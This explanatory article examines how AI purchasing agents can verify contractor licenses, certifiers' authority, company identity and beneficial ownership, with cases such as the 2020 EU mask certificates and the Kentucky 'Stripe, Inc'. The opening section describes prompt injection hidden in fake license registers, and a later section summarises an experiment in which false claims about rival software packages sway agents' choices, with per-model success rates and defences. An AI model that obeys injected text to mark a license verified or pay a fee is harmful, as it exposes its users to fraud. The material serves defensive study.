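A fake register might contain hidden instructions for AI systems to mark the license as verified, or to call a number and pay a verification fee. CSLB's real forms page has a warning that the board never requests or accepts payments by phone, but an agent on the fake site wouldn't see it.

Using the official site makes prompt injection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because contractors choose some of the words in their records. The business whose license the board reissued in 2025 is called "California Certified". CSLB's *Contractor's License Detail for License # 1131647* is the record of a firm with "Low Voltage Specialist" in its name, but the firm's only license class is C-10, electrical. There is no sign that either firm meant to mislead anyone, but a language model skimming these records could mistake the first firm's name for a state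 endorsement or get the second firm's class wrong.

Ordinary software should extract the number, status, class and dates from their usual places on the page and give the model only those fields. If the model needs the business name, the software can label it as the contractor's own wording. The agent should also have a fixed rule that no web page can authorise a payment or cancel a check. If the software can't find a field because the board has redesigned its site, it should report "unknown" and not hand the whole page to the model.

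### A register lookup compared with a signed credential

| | Register lookup | Signed credential |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Shows what the board has entered so far | Fixed when signed; a status list adds later withdrawals |
| Privacy | The board's server can log which license someone looked up | A shared status list hides which license the agent is checking |
| Coverage | About 290,000 contractors in California alone | Only licenses whose issuers have started signing them |
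| Forgery | Depends on reaching the genuine site | Depends on having the issuer's genuine key |
| Link to the bidder | None, since anyone can quote a number | A holder's key, if the credential includes one |

The register's biggest advantage for a homeowner may be that the bidder doesn't choose what it contains. A wallet sends the credentials its owner approves, and few contractors would choose to share a complaint against them. The electrician's record in the register included a complaint link along with the license class and the bond.

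A signed credential connects the license to the bidder better than a register lookup does. A lookup can confirm that license 1131647 is active, but not that the person who emailed the number holds the license. If the credential is tied to the holder's key, the agent could check during the exchange that the bidder controls that key, without phoning the firm.

An agent can narrow the privacy difference by downloading the master list and searching it on its own computer, so that the board learns only that someone downloaded the list. The agent is then working from older data, as it is with a cached status list.

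If a board offered both a signed credential and a register, an agent could use the credential to connect the bidder to the license and the register to check the license's current status and any complaints. For a California contractor today, the agent will usually have only the register, so calling the phone number in the record matters more.

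## Whether the issuer was entitled to make the claim

Suppose the low voltage bidder also sends the homeowner's agent a certificate approving its crew for work on electrical panels. The issuer calls itself the National Panel Safety Institute. Its digital signature is valid, and its website confirms that it issued the certificate. The agent now knows who issued the certificate, but not whether the institute has any authority over who may replace a panel in California.

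The problem is older than AI agents. *Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) asked "Who made it trusted?" about companies that vouch for public keys. Such a company may protect its own keys perfectly and still have no authority to say who can sign a million-dollar purchase order.

### Where an issuer's authority comes from

The simplest source of authority is a statute that names the issuer. California law gives the Contractors State License Board the power to license contractors, so an agent that has reached the board's own register doesn't need to check the board's authority any further. The agent would find no law that gives the National Panel Safety Institute a similar power.

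The law often lets any body that meets certain conditions issue certificates, rather than naming a specific issuer. Governments then rely on accreditation to decide which bodies are competent. Italy's national accreditation body, Accredia, had accredited 1,975 certifiers, inspectors and laboratories by the end of 2020, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). Italian law requires accreditation for some of their work, including inspections of electrical systems. Accreditors in different countries agree to recognise each other's accreditations, so an American buyer may receive a certificate whose authority depends on accreditation in Italy.

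For electronic signatures and related services, software can check an issuer's approval in the EU's trusted lists. Each member country publishes a signed, machine-readable list of the companies it has approved to provide these services, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. An agent that starts from the Commission's file can find every approved company in the EU. Each company is approved only for the services named in its entry.

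A trust registry can do the same job for any field. O'Donnell, Kesselman and Reed (2026), in *ToIP Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0*, define a standard way for software to ask such a registry two kinds of question:

- Authorisation: has authority A authorised B to take a certain action on a certain thing? One example asks whether the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators has authorised a state's motor vehicle department to issue driver's licenses.
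- Recognition: does authority A accept B as an authority in its own right? France, for instance, can recognise Germany as an issuer of passports without having any power over Germany.

A query can also include a time, so an agent can ask whether an issuer had authority on the day it signed a credential.

The protocol standardises the question, but the reliability of the answer depends on the authority behind it. O'Donnell and colleagues let companies, churches and online communities act as authorities, provided their own members recognise them. The National Panel Safety Institute could set up its own registry and use it to confirm that the institute may certify electricians. An agent therefore has to get the authority's identifier from a source other than the bid, as it does with an issuer's key.

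*TRQP Security & Privacy Profile (TSPP) v0.5.0* lists more ordinary failures: an attacker might redirect the query to a different registry, a cached answer might predate a withdrawal of authorisation, or two registries might use the same word for different actions. Adoption of TRQP is at an early stage. For example, in *What role might the Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) have in GRID*, a member of the foundation that publishes the protocol suggests using it for a UN directory of registrars that national governments have authorised.

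### One chain, link by link

A clinic's agent that buys FFP2 respirators (masks that filter out fine particles) in the EU has a longer chain to check. Authority passes from the law to the mask in five steps.

1. EU Regulation 2016/425 puts these masks in its highest risk category, so a manufacturer can't approve them alone. It needs a notified body, which is a certifier that a member country has designated to assess particular products.

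2. A national accreditation body, such as Accredia, usually assesses whether the certifier is competent for this kind of product.

3. The certifier's government designates it and notifies the European Commission. The Commission lists the certifier in a public database called NANDO, with a four-digit number and the products it may assess.

4. The notified body examines the mask and issues an "EU type-examination certificate". It, or another notified body, then checks production. Łukasiewicz's *Conformity Assessment*, a Polish institute's description of this service, puts the product checks at one or more a year, at random intervals.

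5. The manufacturer prints the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules, next to the number of the notified body that checks production.

Any of these steps can fail while everything below it looks sound. Accredia's *Provvedimento sanzionatorio* (2026), a one-page sanction notice, suspended from January 19 GCerti Italy's entire accreditation for certifying management systems. In April, Accredia suspended another certifier's accreditations for products and inspections. As with a license, the agent has to look up the certifier's current status, which it can do using the QR code on Accredia's electronic accreditation certificates.

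Forgers target lower links in the chain. *Suspicious certificates for PPE* (2020), a warning from the European Safety Federation, the trade association of suppliers of personal protective equipment (PPE), lists altered certificates from real notified bodies. It also lists a certificate from "BSI Test Limited", a name that an agent could easily confuse with that of the notified body BSI.

In 2020 the most common failure was at the third step. Intertek's *Safety Gate (Previously called RAPEX) 2020 PPE Recalls* counts 164 EU safety alerts about protective equipment that year. In 76 of them, the appropriate notified body had not certified the product.

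### The mask certificates of 2020

When Covid-19 reached Europe, many of the institutions that rushed to buy respirators had never bought them before. Sellers offered them certificates bearing the names of established European certifiers. Some were forgeries, but many were genuine documents from companies that had no authority to certify masks.

Ente Certificazione Macchine (ECM), based near Bologna, was the company that came up most often in OCCRP's *Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020). ECM was a notified body (number 1282), authorized to certify goods such as radio equipment but not protective equipment. Reporters confirmed that it had issued at least 66 certificates for protective equipment that year. One customer was a Chinese exporter whose 3,000 masks reached Lithuania's Central Prison Hospital in boxes with CE marks. Nobody had tested the masks to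 European standards, but the hospital's director told the reporters, "After we received the face masks, we had no doubts."

ECM said it had never claimed to certify the masks under EU law. It told the European Safety Federation that it had only reviewed technical documents on a voluntary basis, that its customers knew this, and that using its number on masks was fraud. The manufacturers who paid for the review may have known what it covered. But a hospital further down the supply chain saw only the paper, which carried the CE logo, according to *Bogus and suspicious certificates for PPE for COVID 19*, a warning from the British trade body BSIF.

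Asking the issuer would not have exposed the problem. Several certifiers let buyers check a certificate on their websites, but the European Safety Federation warned that a "valid" result "only means that the institute recognises that they have issued" it. This seriously limits primary-source verification, because an agent can get an accurate answer from a body that was not entitled to issue the certificate.

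Checking whether ECM was accredited would not have helped either. On April 7, 2020, the accreditor Accredia asked all certifiers, in its *Circolare Informativa DC N.07/2020* (2020), to stop issuing voluntary documents for products that need a notified body. It complained that many of these documents used the CE logo and references to EU law to look like valid type certificates. OCCRP describes this as a censure of ECM, although the circular names no company. A month later, Accredia's *Provvedimenti sanzionatori* (2020) named ECM and another certifier, Celab. The penalty was a six-month ban on extending their accreditations, with closer surveillance. Both kept the accreditations they already had, so ECM was accredited throughout.

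Looking up number 1282 in NANDO and reading the list of products would have shown whether the issuer was entitled to certify this one. Ideally, the agent checks the law before it looks up the issuer, because starting with the certificate lets the seller choose which issuer the agent investigates. The agent finds out which document the product needs and who may issue it, then compares the answer with what the seller has sent.

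A worthless certificate doesn't prove that a mask is bad. The European Safety Federation accepted that some of the masks might be safe, and suggested testing them. But in Swedish tests that OCCRP cites, masks with fake or questionable papers failed minimum requirements more than half the time.

The practice continued after the shortage ended. The European Commission's *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation* (2022) reports that by September 2022 authorities had found voluntary certificates for civil explosives and fireworks. It reminds governments that a notified body may not use its number for products outside its designation. In June 2026, Ente Certificazione Macchine was still updating its public list of people misusing its name and number.

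### The difference between "A says p" and p

Computer scientists have a precise notation for what went wrong with the masks. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, trace it to a 1993 system of logic for deciding who may use a computer's resources. In this logic, "A says p" records that A made the statement p. It doesn't allow anyone to conclude p. For that, the verifier also needs "A controls p", which is shorthand for a rule:

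(A says p) → p

"A controls p" means that if A says p, the verifier may treat p as true. With the mask certificates, p is "this mask meets EU rules". A genuine certificate from ECM established "ECM says p". Buyers concluded p, but nobody had given them the other premise they needed, "ECM controls p".

A verifier can derive "A controls p" from a higher body's statement. For example, if Italy says that a certifier controls statements about masks, and Italy controls which Italian certifiers have that authority, then the certifier controls those statements. The higher body's authority must be established in the same way, until the verifier reaches a party that it accepts without further proof, such as a legislature. The result entitles the verifier to rely on p but doesn't guarantee that p is true, because a properly designated body can still approve a defective mask.

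Older security software distinguished between who made a statement ("says") and whether they had the authority to make it ("controls") because its inputs were structured statements with the speaker attached. A language model comparing products in a catalogue can lose track of which seller wrote which description, even though the catalogue records this.

### A false claim about a rival

Louck and colleagues tested what happens then. A coding agent has to add a package to a project from a package registry, an online catalogue of ready-made software for programmers, and finds two candidates. The first, connreef, was updated in August 2026 and has 4.2 million downloads a week. The second, poolwarden, was last updated in June 2025 and has 61,000. But poolwarden's publisher states in the package's description that it is "the maintained successor to connreef" and that connreef's development has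 been frozen. This is false, and the agent installs poolwarden.

The publisher hasn't broken into anything or given the agent any instructions, so defences against prompt injection have nothing to detect. Among contractors, the equivalent would be a bidder that mentions in its profile that a nearby competitor has stopped taking residential work.

The main experiment used 24 pairs of packages from four registries. Each pair appeared in three versions, in which the catalogue facts favoured the honest package by a narrow, medium or wide margin, so each model made 72 decisions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the package with the false claim in all 72, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose it in 59. Neither model picked the wrong package in 180 control decisions, which omitted the false claim and included some additional pairs.

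Louck and colleagues then attached a valid digital signature to the entry. The false claim still prevailed in 69 of 72 decisions, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In 36 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. But the signature proved only that the publisher had released its own package, which nobody disputed, and was not evidence about the state of anyone else's package.

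### The admissibility rule

The remedy that Louck and colleagues propose is to check the speaker's standing, meaning its entitlement to make a given claim about a given subject, whether or not the claim is true. They break each claim into four parts: the speaker s, the subject u, the property p that the claim is about, and the value v that it gives for that property. Here p stands for a property, such as whether a package is still maintained, and not for a whole statement. The rule is:

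- ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u, so anyone may speak about themselves.
- It is true if s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), the set of parties that the catalogue's operator has designated to speak about that property.
- Otherwise it is false.

For the sentence about connreef, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is the state of maintenance and v is "frozen". Poolwarden isn't connreef, and no registry has designated it to report on other people's maintenance, so the claim is inadmissible. The rule's main advantage is that it never uses v. Checking who wrote the sentence takes one lookup and doesn't require knowing the developers' plans, which would be necessary to decide whether connreef really is frozen.

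The rule is exact, but Louck and colleagues use a language model to turn marketing prose into the four parts. When the model flags a claim, the system deletes the sentence containing it and lets the agent decide again.

### Telling the model who is speaking

A less drastic option than deleting text would be to label each description with its publisher's name and let the agent draw its own conclusions. The table shows the results of several approaches with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The third column covers 353 honest pairs of packages, where ideally nothing would change.

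| What the system did | False claim still won | Honest choices changed | Description kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled each description with its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% | 100% |
| Added a warning that nobody checks claims about other packages | 51 of 72 | 9.3% | 100% |
| Marked the claim itself as unverified and not to be relied on | 3 of 72 | 2.8% | 100% |
| Deleted the sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% | 86% |
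| Deleted the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% | 0% |

Labelling the false claim made no difference. The model would repeat that one package's publisher "explicitly states" that the other package had been retired, and then choose as if that were true.

Marking the claim itself worked much better, but it failed three times. In one case, the model described the mark as a registry warning about the honest package, so a note meant to discredit the claim gave it the registry's authority. The comparison with deletion also slightly favors marking, because Louck and colleagues later reread only the deletion results, which raised that rate from 1.7% to 2.6%.

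### What the check costs honest sellers

The check flagged only 6 of 645 honest pairs (0.9%) in ordinary text from software packages and Amazon listings. Three of the five flagged packages made claims about another package, such as one that described itself as a faster replacement for a rival. The other two flags were mistakes over names. A second language model flagged about as many entries on nearly the same set, but both models flagged only two of the eight entries that either flagged. An operator can therefore predict the number of sellers the check will affect much more reliably than it can predict which sellers they will be.

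When the system deleted sentences only from flagged entries, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked and changed none of 348 honest choices. A less selective version, which deleted every sentence that looked like a claim about a rival, changed 0.9% of honest choices with gpt-oss-120b and 2.6% with Gemini. Louck and colleagues read all twelve changed choices and judged that four were worse. Most sellers lost no text, but those that lost some kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions on average, partly because the software often deleted harmless sentences sellers wrote about themselves.

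### Thirteen more models

Models vary widely in how easily a rival's claim sways them. Louck and colleagues put the same cases to 13 more models, which sided with the false claim in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%). GPT-5.5 never did so in 24 cases, while Mistral Nemo did in 63 of 72. Bigger and newer models weren't reliably safer. In a separate test, where models had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 again chose correctly all 72 times, but Claude Opus 5 tried to install the wrong package 43 times.

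Of the 426 successful attacks, 44 still worked after the sentence was deleted. The claim didn't cause some of these. One small model kept mistaking the older of two dates for the newer, and chose badly even without a description. After allowing for such errors, Louck and colleagues put the remainder at 7.3%. They had predicted that the attack would still work on at most one model, but it worked on five.

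### How far the results reach

Louck and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, all in English. A language model scored most of the outcomes, and people checked samples. The experiments stopped at the agent's decision, so no agent installed anything.

The attack's success also depends on what the agent is looking for. When the agent had to choose between Amazon products by their displayed star ratings, the attack succeeded in only 3% to 7% of decisions. In another set of shopping scenarios, where the false claim was that a rival product had been discontinued, it succeeded 39 times out of 75. Louck and colleagues describe those scenarios as another group's work, but their reference list credits the same three authors. No other team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal.

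For a homeowner's agent, the most important gap in the rule is that it accepts anyone's claims about themselves. It admits "state-licensed, electrical systems" in the C-7 bidder's cover note because the bidder wrote it about itself. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest published attack on agents' choice of tools also passes, because it consists entirely of claims about the attacker's own tool. The rule suits facts that a seller is well placed to report, such as its prices and opening hours, but only the licensing board can grant a license. A developer could drop the rule's first line for licenses, certifications and accreditations, so that the agent accepts these only from the bodies in AUTHORITY(p).

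Someone then has to decide which bodies those are. Louck and colleagues suggest accepting deprecation flags from the registry, claims about successors from the original project's owner, and security warnings from recognised security teams. They leave open who would settle a dispute. A marketplace that draws up the list for its own sellers has an incentive to leave out its critics. The choice is easier for licensed trades because the law usually specifies the issuer.

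The agent also has to be sure that a statement comes from a body on the list. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for what a group of agents should store as fact. A rule based on the type of source rejected mere copies of a claim, but it accepted false claims labelled as register documents in 95% of cases. An agent that fetches the record from the board's own site doesn't have to trust such a label.

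Strict enforcement could also silence people who are telling the truth. Suppose a competitor with no standing to make claims about the bidder's license warns that it was suspended in June. A system that deleted the warning would leave the homeowner worse off. Louck and colleagues had to delete such claims because no register records whether a software project is frozen. But California keeps a register of contractors' licenses, so the agent can look up the bidder's number instead of relying on the competitor.

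## Which business this is, and who owns and controls it

A contractor's license names a business, but more than one business can have that name. The licensing board's record may be correct but describe a different company from the one asking the homeowner for a deposit. The agent therefore has to match the license to a single legal entity, which is a person, company or other body that can make contracts and be sued. For some deals, it also needs to know which people own and run that entity.

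### The second Stripe

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc". The well-known Stripe, which processes card payments for websites, is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll could lawfully register the name because no US authority keeps company names unique nationwide.

He then bought an extended-validation (EV) certificate for his website. An ordinary web certificate shows only that its holder controls a web address. For an EV certificate, the issuer also checks that a registered company exists and controls the site. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour on the work. The certificate was issued about 48 hours after he incorporated the company.

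At the time, Apple's Safari browser showed the company's name instead of the web address for sites with an EV certificate. Carroll warned that an attacker would no longer need a convincing web address (quoted in Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*). Apple stopped displaying the name the following September (Willison, 2018, *18th September 2018*).

The certificate was accurate. Security writer Scott Helme quotes the industry's rules in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*. Under those rules, an EV certificate identifies a company by its name, address, place of incorporation and registration number. Browsers displayed little more than the name, but an agent's software can read the other fields, and in this case would have found a company from Kentucky. The same rules include a warning that a certificate gives no assurance that the company is in business, obeys the law or is safe to deal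 with.

Even within Kentucky, the name alone doesn't identify the company. The state's register has entries for both Carroll's company (Kentucky Secretary of State, *Stripe, Inc*) and the payments company, which filed an annual report (Kentucky Secretary of State, *Annual Report*, 2021) because it also does business there.

| | Carroll's company | The payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the register | Stripe, Inc | STRIPE, INC. |
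| Kentucky number | 1004132 | 1034783 |
| Home state | Kentucky | Delaware |
| Formation date in the register | December 6, 2017 | September 28, 2018 |
| Principal office | Richmond, Kentucky | San Francisco |

The 2018 date is presumably when the payments company registered in Kentucky, since it was already well known when Carroll borrowed its name. An agent that assumed the older entry was the original company would choose the wrong Stripe. Carroll's company later became inactive and lost its good standing, but an agent that checked its standing the week he bought the certificate would probably have found nothing wrong.

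The certificate's status was no better a guide. Its issuer, Comodo CA, revoked it in March 2018, and Helme accused the company of acting to protect its reputation. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018), the issuer's own statement, attributes the revocation to an employee who thought that Carroll was impersonating the payments company. The issuer called the revocation an error and apologised. A second issuer, GoDaddy, sold Carroll a replacement in April and revoked it overnight. Throughout, Carroll's company remained the same lawful business, separate from the payments company.

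### Registration numbers and the LEI

A registration number identifies a company much better than its name does, provided the agent also records which register issued it. The payments commentator David Birch (2026) points out in *The Know-Your-Business Business* that national registration numbers are unique only within one jurisdiction. Company 1004132 in Kentucky may be unrelated to company 1004132 somewhere else.

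To match a contractor's license to a company, the agent can take the business name, legal form and address from the board's record and look for the same company in the state's business register. It then compares that company with the one named in the contract and the one that owns the bank account. Suppose the license belongs to Elm Electric, Inc., but the contract names Elm Electric Services LLC. These are separate entities even if they share an owner, a van and a phone number. The Inc.'s license doesn't permit the LLC to do the work, and a homeowner with a complaint might find that the company they paid has no license and no bond.

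Some honest bidders won't match company records. A self-employed electrician may have no registered company, and a firm may trade under a name other than its legal one. The agent should ask the bidder about a mismatch before rejecting the bid.

For cross-border deals, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is the closest thing to a worldwide company number. The G20 countries introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. Accredited issuers assign the codes under the supervision of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), and anyone can look one up for free.

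A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) has 20 characters, and the last two are check digits. To test a code, software replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, reads the result as one long number and divides it by 97. The remainder must be 1. This test catches nearly all typing mistakes, but it can't detect when a fraudster has copied another company's valid code.

The main weakness of the LEI is that few companies have one. GLEIF (2026) counted just over 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June. The commercial database Orbis tracks more than 625 million companies, according to Birch, so there is about one active LEI for every 200 companies. Most holders have an LEI because a financial regulation requires it, so an electrician is unlikely to have one.

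Many of the existing records are also out of date. Holders are supposed to renew every year, when the issuer checks the data again, but GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) reports that only 61.9% of LEIs were in good standing at the end of March. LEI Worldwide, a vendor, calculates from GLEIF's data that 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed by April. China's non-renewal rate was 97.7%, which makes the system less useful for an importer's agent checking Chinese suppliers. A lapsed LEI still identifies the right company, but the address on record may be years old.

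Issuers do better on names and addresses than on ownership. They fully confirmed the basic details of 87.6% of holders against public sources, while 89% of holders reported no direct parent. A parent here is another organisation that includes the company in its consolidated accounts, so a company owned entirely by one individual correctly reports none. The agent therefore can't conclude from an empty parent field that nobody controls the company, and it won't find the controlling individual's name in the record.

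### Stolen numbers in the freight business

Anyone can quote a company's registration or license number, and in American trucking thieves exploit this on a large scale. Companies with goods to move often hire truckers through brokers, who advertise loads on online boards. Brokers look up each bidder by its USDOT number, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) assigns. The UCR Plan (2020), which runs a registration scheme for interstate carriers, classes unauthorised use of another carrier's number as fraud and identity theft.

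The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how thieves steal cargo by impersonating carriers. They email a carrier, perhaps about a bad service rating, and include a link that installs software for controlling the carrier's computers. They then bid for real loads in the carrier's name. When they win one, they pass the job to another driver with altered paperwork and a new destination. That driver may not know about the fraud, and the carrier may learn of it only when a broker calls about a missing load.

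The thieves also log in to the federal register and change the carrier's contact details. An agent that calls the number in the official record, which is a good way to check a contractor's bid, then reaches the thieves. An older number may not be safe either. Verisk (2026), whose CargoNet business tracks cargo theft, warns that criminals have also compromised carriers' phone systems.

An agent that books freight should therefore keep dated copies of register entries and treat a recently changed phone number or email address as a reason to stop. It can then contact the carrier through details it saved before the change, or ask the insurer for the contact details on the policy. The FBI also recommends confirming each pickup by a second method before releasing the goods, and photographing the driver, the license and the truck's plates, which somebody at the loading dock has to do.

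Losses from cargo theft are rising even though the number of thefts is falling. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports 2,072 incidents from January to September 2026, 25% fewer than a year earlier, with estimated losses up 39% to $718.9 million. The FBI's figure for all of 2025 was nearly $725 million. These totals include ordinary thefts, such as break-ins to parked trailers. But the share of fictitious pickups, in which criminals obtain goods by deception, rose from 18% to roughly 25% in the third quarter. In one Manhattan case that Verisk helped investigate, prosecutors allege that a ring stole nearly $5 million of goods through impersonation.

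Part of the problem was that the register accepted almost anyone. Until May 2026, an applicant needed only an email address, a name and a physical address, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). The new system, Motus, requires a government-issued ID and a face scan, and an outside company confirms that the business is real. The department says in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that Motus checks the business again for riskier changes, such as a new legal name or employer number. How well it stops the thieves the FBI describes will depend on whether it also guards against false changes to a phone number or an insurance entry. In the first full quarter after the launch, thefts fell by a third from a year earlier but the share involving deception grew, so the figures don't show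 whether Motus is working.

Some criminals now buy real carriers instead of impersonating them. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) reports that they do this through social media and specialised brokers, and that such sales are frequent and largely unregulated. The company making the bid then really does have the name, number, insurance and years of safe deliveries it claims, so an agent that only identifies the company won't notice that its owners have changed.

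### The steps of a business check

Banks and payment companies call their checks on the people behind a business "know your business" (KYB). Suppose an electrical wholesaler's agent plans to order $80,000 of copper cable from a trading company it has never used. A full KYB check would go as follows.

1. Existence and good standing. The agent finds the trading company in its home register by number and reads its status. Good standing usually means that a company has filed its reports and paid its fees, and is no judgment of its honesty. Kentucky's site also lets visitors validate a certificate of existence, so an agent doesn't have to rely on the seller's copy. The formation date is worth a look too, since a company formed last spring can't have supplied cable for the twenty years in its brochure.

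2. Directors and authority to sign. Many registers list a company's directors or officers. Kentucky's 2021 report for the payments company, for instance, gives John Collison as president. The list doesn't prove that the person sending the emails is Collison, or that a sales manager who isn't on it may sign an $80,000 contract. Germany's commercial register records whether a director can sign alone or needs a colleague's signature. Elsewhere, the agent may have to ask a listed officer to confirm the manager's authority. Birch hopes that software will eventually check such roles through the vLEI, a digitally signed form of the LEI.

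3. Beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. The agent asks for a list of shareholders, and where a shareholder is itself a company, asks who owns that one, until it reaches people. Disclosure rules commonly cover anyone who holds 25% or more, together with at least one person who runs the company. If the trail ends at a company in a country that keeps ownership secret, the agent should record the owner as unknown.

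4. Sanctions screening. Software compares the company, its directors and its owners with official lists of people and organisations that governments have sanctioned. The US list is free to download. Names alone produce many false matches, so the agent also needs details such as a date of birth. If it rejects everyone who shares a name with a listed person, it will refuse a lot of innocent people. If it demands an exact match, it will miss a listed person whose name has several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

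5. Continued monitoring. The trading company may change hands after the first order, or a government may sanction one of its owners. The agent should repeat the relevant checks before a large payment, and whenever the seller changes its directors, owners or bank details.

All this is expensive, even for specialists. Birch cites a Juniper Research estimate that financial firms spent about $20 billion in 2025 on systems for checking customers and businesses. He believes most of the money goes on repeatedly collecting the same evidence from the same registers.

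### Who has to make these checks

The duty to check a customer's identity and ownership falls mainly on financial firms. US law requires banks to verify the identity of customers who open accounts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this requirement to tying an AI agent's actions to a human being. US banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers must also identify the beneficial owners of companies that become their customers. The EU imposes similar duties on a longer list of firms, including accountants, estate agents and cryptocurrency companies.

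Some online marketplaces have a narrower duty under the US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023. They must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of any seller that makes at least 200 sales of new goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within a year. This check helps an agent buying a circuit breaker on such a site, but not one hiring someone to install it, because the act doesn't cover services.

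A homeowner who hires an electrician has no general duty to find out who owns the firm, and using an AI agent doesn't create one. Sanctions law doesn't require the homeowner to screen the firm either, but it prohibits everyone in the United States from doing business with a seller covered by sanctions. The Treasury can fine a buyer who didn't know the seller was covered.

Even a careful agent acting for a consumer would struggle to verify a business's owners the way a bank does. A bank can refuse to open an account until the owners produce their passports. An electrician asked for the same by a homeowner's agent would probably find another customer, and with good reason, since sending passport scans to strangers risks identity theft. The agent could search a commercial ownership database instead, but the fee would be hard to justify for one small job.

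The agent can partly rely on checks that a bank has already made. If it pays only into an account in the company's own name, the seller has at least satisfied a bank that the company exists. In the UK and the euro area, the payer's bank compares the payee's name with the name on the account before it sends a transfer, so the agent can see a mismatch before paying. But this check compares only names, so Carroll's company could have passed it by opening an account as "Stripe, Inc".

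Reusable company identities might eventually give consumers' agents more information about a business. Birch describes a British plan for a Digital Company ID, which more than 70 organisations helped to design, and the EU's proposed business wallet, which could hold a company's tax numbers and LEI. Companies wouldn't have to use the EU wallet, and the British scheme has yet to produce a working prototype. Both would also depend on how well a company is first checked. Birch warns that if a shell company passes that check with a set of PDFs, its agent will have a properly signed credential with no real business behind it.

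### Three owners with 20% each

Suppose the cable seller passes the first two steps of the check and truthfully declares one beneficial owner, a businesswoman with 40% of the shares. The agent screens her and finds nothing. It may still be illegal for an American to buy from the seller.

The other 60% belongs to three men under US sanctions, who own 20% each. None reaches the 25% disclosure threshold, so none appears in the declaration. But under its 50 percent rule, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds up the shares of all sanctioned owners. If the total is at least 50%, OFAC treats the company as sanctioned, even if the company itself is not on any list.

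| Shareholder | Holding | Reaches 25%? | Counts toward OFAC's 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 40% | Yes | No |
| First sanctioned man | 20% | No | Yes, running total 20% |
| Second sanctioned man | 20% | No | Yes, running total 40% |
| Third sanctioned man | 20% | No | Yes, running total 60% |

Since 60% is more than 50%, US law treats the cable company as blocked, even if the men did not plan this or do not know each other. Americans may not deal with the company and must freeze any of its property that they hold.

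A holding company can make their shares look smaller still. Suppose each of the three men owns a third of a holding company that owns half of the cable seller. Disclosure rules usually measure a person's indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the chain, so each man has 1/3 × 50%, or about 16.7%. OFAC works down the chain one company at a time. Sanctioned people own all of the holding company, so OFAC treats it as blocked, and because it owns 50% of the cable seller, the seller is blocked too. An agent that multiplied the percentages and then added the three stakes would also get 50% here, but that method can fail. If the men owned only 60% of the holding company between them, the method would give 30%, but the seller would still be blocked.

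The rule is based only on ownership. A sanctioned man who runs the company but owns 10% of it doesn't cause it to be blocked, although an American still may not sign a contract with him. Unlike the American rule, Britain's covers companies that a sanctioned person controls, and it doesn't normally add up separate holdings unless the owners act together. The cable seller could therefore be blocked under American sanctions but not under British ones.

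If the wholesaler's agent asks only for "beneficial owners", it will get the 40% shareholder's name, and the sanctions check will come back clean. It should instead ask for every shareholder, however small, or ask the seller to state in writing whether sanctioned people together own half or more of it. A false answer would at least be evidence against the seller.

### What the ownership registers contain now

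In the US, the agent has almost no official source for checking the seller's answer. The Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to create a national register of beneficial owners, and the Treasury expected more than 32 million companies to report in the first year. But in March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, exempted every company formed in the US. The reporting requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state, and even they don't have to report American owners. Arbel and colleagues cite the statute as requiring ownership reports from certain businesses, which now means only these foreign companies.

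Consumers would have gained little from the original plan anyway, because a homeowner's agent could not have searched the database. Congress reserved it for government agencies and, with a customer's consent, for financial institutions checking that customer.

The UK's register, Companies House, is the most useful one for an agent. It publishes the names of directors and of people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and software can query it for free. For years it accepted nearly anything that companies filed. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and major owners have had to verify their identity, typically with a passport or driving licence, and existing ones had about a year to do the same.

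These checks make it harder to register a company under an invented name, but they don't show that the named person is really in charge. A fraudster can pay someone with a genuine passport to pose as the owner, and the register will then contain a verified identity and a false statement about control. British private companies also file a list of all their shareholders, so the three men who each own 20% of the cable company should be on it. But the new rules don't require people to verify their identity just because they own shares. An agent should search the list for sanctioned names, but treat the names on it as unchecked.

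The EU has moved away from open registers. In November 2022 its Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to information on beneficial owners. Under a 2024 directive, people must show a legitimate interest to get it. Journalists and campaign groups that work on financial crime qualify. So can a person who is likely to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering, which might describe the wholesaler. The register has 12 working days to respond, so an agent that needs the information before it pays has to request it in advance.

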